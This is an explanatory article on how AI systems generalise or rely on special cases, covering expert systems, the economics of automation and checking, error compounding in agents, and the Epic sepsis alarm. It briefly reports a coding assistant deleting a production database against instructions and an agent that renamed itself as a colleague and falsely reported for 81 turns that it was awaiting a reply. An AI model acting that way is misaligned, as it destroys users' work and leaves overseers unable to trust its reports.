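# Generalisation and special-casing in AI systems: adaptability, robustness and reliability in deployment

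## What generalisation and special-casing mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system generalises when it performs well on cases or in settings that its developers did not use to build or tune it. Special-casing means getting particular cases right with methods that work only for those cases. Most working systems do both, and a demonstration seldom shows how much they rely on each.

Two small programs can both correctly report which of the ten years from 2011 to 2020 are leap years, yet work differently. One applies the calendar rule that a leap year is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The other holds a list of three years (2012, 2016 and 2020) and answers yes to those and no to everything else. Anyone who reads the code will see the difference, but an observer who sees only the answers will not, even if the same ten years are tested repeatedly. Telling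 the programs apart requires a new year on which their answers differ, such as 2024; for 2023, both correctly answer no. The list would still score a respectable 80% on the years 2021 to 2030, because most years are not leap years.

Another program checks only whether the year divides by 4. It passes the original ten examples, the next ten, and every year up to 2099, but fails in 2100. This fault would matter in software that calculates the end dates of hundred-year leases, but not in payroll software due for replacement in 2040.

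### Testing on new cases

Training data are the examples used to build a learning system. A held-out case is a test case the builder never saw during development. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed scoring method, so that teams can compare their systems. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was built on and the mix it is used on, as when the leap-year programs are applied to years in the next century instead of this one.

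The usual way to get held-out cases is to shuffle the data and set some aside at random. This catches a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it misses many other faults, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules pass a test on pictures from the same source, because those pictures follow the same patterns, and adding more of them would not help. The network had learned position. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, its performance fell to the level of random guessing.

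Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades generalisation by how far new cases differ from earlier ones. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task from a known source, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. These grades are qualitative, but researchers can measure the distance in artificial worlds. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) does this with worlds built from combinations of rules, where the difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters hold out.

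### Four properties that come apart

People who buy or build AI systems also ask for adaptability, robustness and reliability. These overlap with generalisation, since a changed condition is also a new setting, but a system can have any one of the four without the others. Buyers and builders often treat the three terms as other names for generalisation.

Suppose a program sorts photographs of skin moles taken with one clinic's camera, and is right about nine in ten of the clinic's new patients. It generalises, at least to new patients at that clinic. It may still become much less accurate with another brand of camera, and may need thousands of new photographs to recover. If it is as confident about the patient it gets wrong as about the other nine, its confidence doesn't help the doctor decide whom to examine again.

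A system is more adaptable the less experience it needs in a new setting before it performs well there. For example, a warehouse robot arm adapts quickly if it fumbles every unfamiliar package at first but picks it up nine times in ten after five demonstrations. This is true even if a change of lighting undoes what it learned and its remaining drops follow no pattern.

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions change and it gets no further training. A robust system can still perform poorly. Suppose a voice control has ten fixed commands and recognises them 70% of the time, both in a quiet room and beside a motorway. It is robust to noise, even though users can't predict whether a command will work, an eleventh command does nothing, and adding one takes the manufacturer months. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)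 measures robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1, so the voice control would score 1.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds at its intended work. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position is completely reliable, because it never fails within its operating envelope, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. That envelope is tiny, since the program can't handle a larger board or a changed rule and can't learn to by playing. Chollet denies that such a program generalises at all, because no position can be new to it or to its author. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly to include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). They also point out that a modest system can be highly reliable within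 its envelope, while a highly capable one can be unreliable.

### How special-casing gets in

The simplest way to build special cases into a system is for an engineer to write them by hand. In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers that customers could order in almost any combination of parts, and most systems it sold were one of a kind. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1, a program of if–then rules that checked each order, added whatever was missing and drew up the layout of the 90 or so components. McDermott (1981) recounts in *The Formative Years* that the version he demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. Five months later it had about 750. To his surprise, R1 "needed twice as much knowledge to deal with special situations" as for the basic task. A later rewrite cut the program to about 500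 rules, partly because one general rule could often replace several particular ones. The program then grew again, and about 100 of the new rules dealt with customers who ordered many near-identical machines and wanted them arranged to suit their own needs.

Special-casing of this kind is legitimate. An assembly plant asked for the customer rules, and they made R1 more useful. It becomes a problem when an evaluator credits the system with work the engineer did. Chollet therefore distinguishes how well a system handles situations new to it from how well it handles situations that are also new to its developer. Only the second measure reveals when a system does well because its developer studied the test. Chollet argues that human intelligence tests fail as tests of machines because a programmer can work out the abstract form of the puzzles and code in the solution, as happened in the 1960s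 with a program called ANALOGY.

A system can also acquire special cases that nobody wrote. Training adjusts a system until it gets the training data right, and the system can end up relying on any feature that produces the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because some hospitals see much more pneumonia than others. McDermott could list R1's special cases because engineers had typed them in, whereas the makers of the X-ray program did not know it had any. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a larger data set does not reliably fix the problem, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, for example,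 so a program that looks for grass will find most of them.

Finally, a demonstrator can choose the setting. In 2016 Tesla released a video with a caption saying that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The company's director of Autopilot software testified in 2022 that the video was staged. Boing Boing (2023) reported that the car was following a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened to take control. According to the Reuters story *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, published by KSL, the car could not yet do some of what the video showed, such as stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one.

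A demonstration can mislead even without such a claim. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU held a famous typed conversation about coloured blocks in a simulated box, in which it followed instructions, remembered what it had moved and explained why. Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said he had worked through that dialogue carefully, line by line. A question close to one in the dialogue would probably get an answer. Nobody tried to make the program usable by other people, because "pressure was for something you could demo".

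### From expert systems to general-purpose models

R1 belonged to a family called expert systems, which dominated commercial AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned what they heard into rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called these programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond their limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, however, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before then. When a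 user entered a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was finished, the program replied "unrecognized response", so the user could at least see that it had failed.

R1's first year in use provides a measured example of brittleness. Before adopting the program, Digital ran it on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company expected R1 soon to get at least 90% of orders right. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. McDermott says the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which (bad input and confusion by the person reporting) were not R1's fault. That leaves R1 errors in roughly 24% of orders, about the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50 test orders. The engineers had fixed those 12 mistakes, but new orders exposed others. R1 had been given, in McDermott's words, "only a tiny fraction of the set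 of possible orders".

R1 still saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy. Within a year or so it had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. A narrow system can be worth a great deal if its owner can afford to keep adding cases, though that depends on how often rare cases occur and how much each one costs.

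Learning systems were meant to spare the engineers this labour. Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), made the best-known case for them in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues from the history of the field that when researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from search and learning, which can use more computing as it gets cheaper. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and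 shapes.

Sutton's argument is persuasive as history, but it concerns general methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system, such as the 1997 chess machine, which could only play chess. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a little built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons, because its design rules it out. In that case, human knowledge built into the network would prevent an error that further training on the same pictures could not.

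Sutton himself does not think that learning automatically produces good generalisation. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors on the training data. Sutton argued that if several solutions fit the data, nothing in the procedure favours the one that carries over to new cases, and that networks generalise only because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems, which looks like generalisation. Sutton answered that some problems may have only one solution that gets them all right, so training can find no other. This dispute is about why a system generalises, but somebody about to use it needs to know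 whether it does. With 1900 and 2000 added to the training years, for example, the divide-by-4 rule no longer fits. A training process that ends up with the full calendar rule has perhaps been forced into it, but the system will still be right about 2100.

General-purpose models rely heavily on generalisation. Their developers train one network on an enormous range of text and other data, and users then ask it for a translation, a contract summary or a computer program without adding rules and often without giving examples. Many of these models now work as agents, taking a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

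In 1979 it was an open question whether a program could configure a computer at all, so one good demonstration of R1 went some way towards answering it. A general-purpose model can produce a good demonstration of almost any office task, so a user learns much less from a single success. The user needs to know whether the model does the task everywhere and every time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, which was capable enough for customers to trust it with their software but deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. When they tested 15 models released over two years, they found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

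Two agents with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose one agent fails the same two tasks out of ten on every run, while another fails a different two each time. Both are 80% accurate, but the first agent's owner can give those two tasks to a person and leave the other eight unchecked, while the second agent's owner has to check all ten.

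## How rare cases, errors and checking costs determine value

Whether a system is worth using depends on how often each kind of case comes up, what a correct result is worth and what a wrong one costs. For example, a hypothetical company might receive a million customer requests a year and save $10 of staff time on each one that software handles correctly.

### Rare cases and the cost of rules

The company's engineers can write a rule for one type of request, which costs $500 to write and test. If type *i* comes up nᵢ times a year, each correct result is worth b and the rule costs c, the rule pays for itself within a year only if

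nᵢ × b > c

Here, a rule that stays valid for one year recovers its cost only if it handles more than 50 requests of that type. A rule that stays valid for longer can recover its cost over several years, but many don't last. Digital's engineers changed about half of R1's rules every year.

Suppose there are a million types of request, and their frequency falls as 1/rank, so the second most common type comes up half as often as the most common, and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. The shares have to add up to 1, so the type at rank r makes up 1/(14.39 × r) of all requests, where 14.39 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000. If the engineers start with the most common types, coverage grows as follows.

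| Rules written | Share of requests covered | Yearly requests of the last type covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.07 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only 16 percentage points of coverage. The first 1,000 rules cost $500,000 and save $5.2 million a year, while the next 9,000 cost $4.5 million and save $1.6 million a year. The company should stop at about 1,390 rules, which cover 54% of requests. Each type of request in the other 46% is too rare to justify a rule. Automating those requests would save up to $4.6 million a year, but this would require a system that can handle types it wasn't prepared for.

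A larger company can justify more rules. With ten million requests a year, about 13,900 rules would be worth their cost, covering 70% of requests. Scale can also determine whether a business should buy a custom-built system. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost, though the investment makes much more sense for an industrial bakery. Brookings estimates that individual firms could profitably automate 23% of vision work, measured by pay. If providers served whole industries, the figure could reach 88%.

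### What edge cases cost AI companies

Casado and Bornstein (2020), two investors at Andreessen Horowitz, saw the same problem in the finances of AI companies before general-purpose models were common. *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* reported that these companies' gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) were often 50 to 60%, against 60 to 80% or more for companies selling ordinary software online. In the products the investors had looked at, rare requests could account for as much as 40 to 50% of the intended functionality. A company would sign five or ten good customers and think its product was ready, then fall behind as each new customer brought unfamiliar data. Two carmakers looking for defects might need different training data just because their cameras were in different places. This evidence is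 anecdotal, but the investors had a financial interest in AI companies doing well.

The cost of accuracy tends to rise steeply. Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, imagine a cherry-picking robot that costs $20 million to develop at 80% accuracy, $200 million at 90% and $1 billion at 95%. In this hypothetical case, each percentage point costs an average of $18 million between 80% and 90%, and $160 million between 90% and 95%. A start-up in this position hires people to handle what the robot can't, and may be unable to do without them once it has grown.

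*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimated such a cost curve for computer vision from training experiments and combined it with a survey of 3,778 experts about the accuracy their tasks need. The researchers found that firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people, even where full automation is technically possible. On their estimate, a firm building its own system could profitably automate about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, which is half the Brookings figure. They too found that the share rises sharply when many firms use the same system.

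Casado and Wang expect general-purpose models to avoid much of this trouble because one model can serve many markets, and much of what people ask for, such as stories and pictures, has no single correct answer. When a model writes software, the user reads the result and asks for corrections, so the AI company doesn't need to employ anyone to do this. The work still takes time, so the user bears the cost instead.

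### The success rate needed to run unattended

Suppose the invented company drops its rules and gives every request to a general-purpose model. A success is still worth $10. A failure costs $200, because staff have to refund the customer and undo the damage. If p is the probability of success, b the benefit of a success and L the loss from a failure, the average value of an unchecked task is

p × b − (1 − p) × L

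If a model succeeds with probability p, gaining b from each success and losing L on each failure, its expected value per task is positive only if p is greater than L/(b + L). With b = $10 and L = $200, the threshold is 200/210, or 95.2%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time loses an average of $11 a task, because in ten tasks it gains $90 from nine successes and loses $200 on one failure.

Now suppose an employee checks each result, at a cost of $4, and catches every failure before it reaches a customer. Staff do the failed request by hand, as they would have without the model, so the failure adds no cost. Ten tasks still earn $90 and the checks cost $40, so the same model gains $5 a task.

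Assisted use can therefore be profitable with a much weaker system. With the $4 check, the company breaks even at a success rate of 40%. The check prevents an average loss of (1 − p) × $200, where p is the success rate, so it stops being worth its cost when p passes 98%. Between 95.2% and 98%, the company could make money without checking but would make more with it.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that tools whose output someone reviews get a reliability "discount". For unattended, high-stakes work, they think agents need to be right 99.9 to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stop mattering. By the break-even formula, an agent with those success rates breaks even when a failure costs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a success earns.

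Reviewers miss some failures. If the employee catches only three quarters of them, the gain at 90% disappears, because the model's work brings in $9 a task, the check costs $4 and the missed failures cost an average of $5. Checking can also cost less if the company knows which results to doubt. Suppose the model gives a confidence score with each answer and all its failures fall in the least confident fifth. The company can then check only that fifth, which costs an average of 80 cents a task and leaves a gain of $8.20. This requires good discrimination, which means that the scores separate successes from failures. On one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, most models' scores did this no better than chance.

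The average loss can also hide a rare disaster. If one failure in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest still cost $200, the average loss is about $1,200 and the break-even rate rises from 95.2% to 99.2%. A short trial would probably not include such a failure, so the company would set its threshold too low. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

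### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The company would lose about $73 a task by running this agent unattended. To reach 95.2% over 50 steps, the agent would have to get each step right slightly more than 99.9% of the time.

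That calculation treats every error as final. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error and the success rate rises to 90%. If it repairs 90% of them, the success rate is 95%. Repeating each step can also help. If three independent attempts at a step go to a majority vote, the step fails only when at least two are wrong. This lowers the failure rate per step from 1% to about 0.03%, and the 50-step task succeeds 98.5% of the time.

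*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme version of this approach, in which researchers split a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. Correction is essential at that length, because an agent averaging one uncorrected error per million steps would complete a million-step task only 37% of the time. However, few office tasks divide so neatly, and if an agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, voting among the attempts will select the mistake.

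Agents often fail to use the evidence that would let them recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

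Wang and colleagues used the AI model Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover, but the results suggest that better use of existing evidence could prevent many failures.

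Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents software that lets an agent go back in this way, and reports that it raised success rates on long tasks with several models. However, going back does not unsend an email or cancel a payment, and an agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Under that model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time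 horizon. To reach the company's 95.2%, tasks have to be about a fourteenth as long, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon could work unattended only on tasks of up to 42 minutes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent failed 1% of steps on half its tasks and 10% on the other half, at a constant rate within each task, it would complete 63% of 10-step tasks and 31% of 50-step tasks. Anyone who assumed that all the tasks were equally hard would infer a failure rate of 4.6% per step from the short tasks and 2.3% from the long ones, and might conclude that the agent became more reliable as a task went on.

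Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same task at two lengths. In each experiment, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. A developer who predicts an agent's performance on long tasks by compounding its error rate on short ones may therefore be too optimistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In the alternative it describes, long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

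### The O-ring argument

Economists were studying production of this kind long before AI agents existed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the component that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product requires n tasks, and qᵢ is the average share of the product's full value that survives task i. Leaving out capital, expected output is

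n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everyone works perfectly. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. An improvement is also worth more when the other tasks already go well. Take a product with ten tasks and raise the quality of one from 0.9 to 0.99. If the other nine are at 0.9, output rises by 3.5% of its maximum, but if they are at 0.99, it rises by 8.2%.

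Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that a machine can be worse at a task than the worker it replaces without spoiling the product, because a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the algebra. If a machine takes over one of a job's two tasks, the worker has twice as long for the other and, on the model's assumption that quality rises in proportion to time, does it twice as well. The machine then has to be only half as good as the worker was to keep the product's quality the same. The assumption is generous, since somebody who already gets a task right 95% of the time can't become twice as accurate.

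Checking costs can change which steps a firm should automate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which AI performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the last result. If that check costs t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected cost of repeating the whole chain until it succeeds is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …). In one example, AI succeeds on three steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it is cheaper for a person to do the first two, and the total cost is 35.4. Giving all three to AI and checking only the end result costs 15.6. AI usually fails the middle step, so a person has to check about four attempts on average to get one that is right. The extra checks cost about 11, but the firm saves 31 by not having a person do the first two steps.

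The same reasoning can make the company's 50-step agent worthwhile, even though it succeeds only 61% of the time. If the company repeats each task until the result passes a $4 check, it pays for 1.65 checks on average and gains about $3.40 a task. But this works only if each new attempt has an independent chance of success. If the agent fails the same tasks every time, as in the earlier example of two agents with equal scores, the company would keep paying for checks on tasks the agent never completes. The check must also reveal errors made many steps earlier, and failed attempts must do no harm outside the system.

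Demirer and colleagues found some support for their model in data on real work. AI tends to perform several consecutive steps, and firms are more likely to use it for a given step when it also does the steps on either side. The researchers also predict that improvements in AI may bring little benefit until it is good enough to make a longer chain of AI-performed steps worthwhile, at which point the firm reorganises and gains a lot at once.

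### The case for narrow systems

The calculations so far treat the variety of cases as fixed, but the owners of many profitable machines reduce it. A welding robot in a car factory can repeat stored movements all day because fixtures hold each car body in the same position and a fence keeps people out. The robot would be useless in a repair garage, but the factory doesn't need it to work there. The factory buys fixtures and fences to avoid buying a robot that can work without them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes warehouses abroad designed from the start for machines, and driverless lorries on restricted routes. Driverless taxi companies also limit where and when their cars operate.

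Software companies do this too. In one story from Casado and Bornstein's *Taming the Tail* (2020), LinkedIn had 17,000 entries related to IBM until it began completing company names as users typed. Engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites, wanted to detect hundreds of subtypes of automated visitors. They found six or seven broad categories and trained a separate model for each. Those models ran on a large part of the internet with profit margins like those of ordinary software. The practitioners Casado and Bornstein interviewed advised against using machine learning for problems with no long tail of rare cases.

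Restricting variation can make rare cases matter much less. If frequency falls as 1/rank² instead of 1/rank, ten rules cover 94% of cases and a hundred cover 99.4%, so a more general system can add very little value. The restriction is worthwhile only if it costs less than handling the variety, counting any business the owner turns away.

A narrow system can also be profitable, as long as it recognises the cases it can't handle. The company's 1,390 rules cover only 54% of requests, but if staff deal with the rest, the rules earn $4.7 million in their first year after building costs. That gain would disappear if the software applied the wrong rule to just over one in twenty of the remaining requests, at $200 a mistake.

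AI may make special-casing more attractive. In *Bitter Economics*, Casado (2025) argues that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem, and that much traditional software will survive while AI helps engineers write more of it. If a coding agent cut the cost of a rule from $500 to $5, about 139,000 rules would pay for themselves, and they would cover 86% of the company's requests. Someone would still have to find each rare type of request and check that its rule worked.

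Special-casing is the better investment when a case type is common and stable enough for a dependable rule's gain over the best alternative to cover its cost. If a general-purpose model is available, that gain is what the rule earns beyond what the model would earn on the same requests. A correct rule earns $10 a request and the checked model earns $5, so the rule adds only $5 and needs more than 100 requests a year to recover its $500 cost. Rules are worthwhile for the 694 types above that threshold, which cover about half of all requests.

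| Arrangement | First-year value |
|---|---|
| About 1,390 rules, with staff handling the rest | $4.7 million |
| General-purpose model at 90%, unattended | −$11 million |
| General-purpose model at 90%, every result checked | $5 million |
| 694 rules, with the checked model handling the rest | $7.1 million |

These totals leave out the cost of running the model and assume that it succeeds as often on rare requests as on common ones. If it succeeded on only 60% of the requests that no rule covers, the combination would still earn $5.6 million. Below 40%, the checks would cost more than the model saved, and the company would do better to leave those requests to its staff.

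## A sepsis alarm that did worse in hospitals than its developer reported

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to a large share of US hospitals, offers them an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. It runs inside the records system and is supposed to warn staff before sepsis sets in.

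The first version of the alarm was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and turns the total into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Epic developed the model on records of 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hospitals' computers recalculated the score as often as every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold that each hospital chose for itself. Epic recommended a threshold of 5 to 8. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the alarm.

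Epic reported an area under the curve (explained below) of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the alarm independently on 38,455 hospital stays and measured 0.63, as they reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. With a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight to find one case. Doctors had often already started treatment, and the alarm flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 patients flagged.

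### What the area under the curve measures

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, at every threshold.

Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and five patients without it score 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't gives ten pairs. The 9 is higher than all five scores from patients without sepsis, and the 4 is higher than three of them, so the AUC is 8/10, or 0.8. With a threshold of 6, the alarm catches one of the two cases and raises one false alarm. Halving every score keeps the ranking the same, so the AUC is still 0.8, but no score reaches 6 and the alarm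 never sounds.

The AUC also ignores how common sepsis is. If an alarm catches a share *s* of cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of other patients, and a share *p* of all patients have sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When 7% of patients have sepsis, an alarm that flags 60% of them and 10% of other patients is correct for 31% of the patients it flags. When only 2% have sepsis, that share falls to 11%. An alarm with a good AUC can therefore give mostly false alerts in a hospital where sepsis is rare.

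### An alarm that followed the doctors

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

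The alarm's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were generated. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated that accuracy three times for 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, each time excluding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
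| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The alarm did better at Michigan than Epic had reported when scored most generously, but no better than guessing on the measure that matters most to a doctor. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the alarm used some of those orders, including antibiotics, as inputs. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reveal the outcome the alarm is meant to predict.

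Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the difficulty is therefore that the patient's record contains little evidence of sepsis that early.

Other hospitals saw the same delay. At five Colorado hospitals, Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, found an AUC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. But the alarm typically reached its threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis got the alert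 after sepsis had begun.

### How hospitals differ

Leakage would make the alarm late even in the hospitals whose records Epic used. Distribution shift adds errors in other hospitals, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

The mix of patients can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

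Sepsis is also more common in some hospitals than in others. If nothing else changes, a higher sepsis rate leaves the AUC the same and makes a larger share of alerts correct, but in practice other things do change. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives results for nine hospitals in one network. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients, since the alarm also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The link between sepsis rate and AUC is loose, however. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, while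 another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60.

A new threshold may be enough when only the frequency of sepsis changes, but the model needs new weights when its inputs mean something different. For example, a lactate test is a weaker sign of sepsis at a hospital that orders one for every emergency patient than at one that orders it only on suspicion. The link between measurements and sepsis also varies between wards in the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of the clinical measurements it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, against 38% in intensive care. Some of that difference may be due to the number of patients, because links are easier to establish in larger groups. Scores based on fixed rules lost accuracy on wards where their measurements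 were less informative, while machine-learning models lost less.

Finally, hospitals and researchers use different definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits, using the same scores from Epic's revised model. The definitions yielded 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, with AUCs of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. Two studies can therefore report very different accuracy for the same model and patients if they define sepsis differently.

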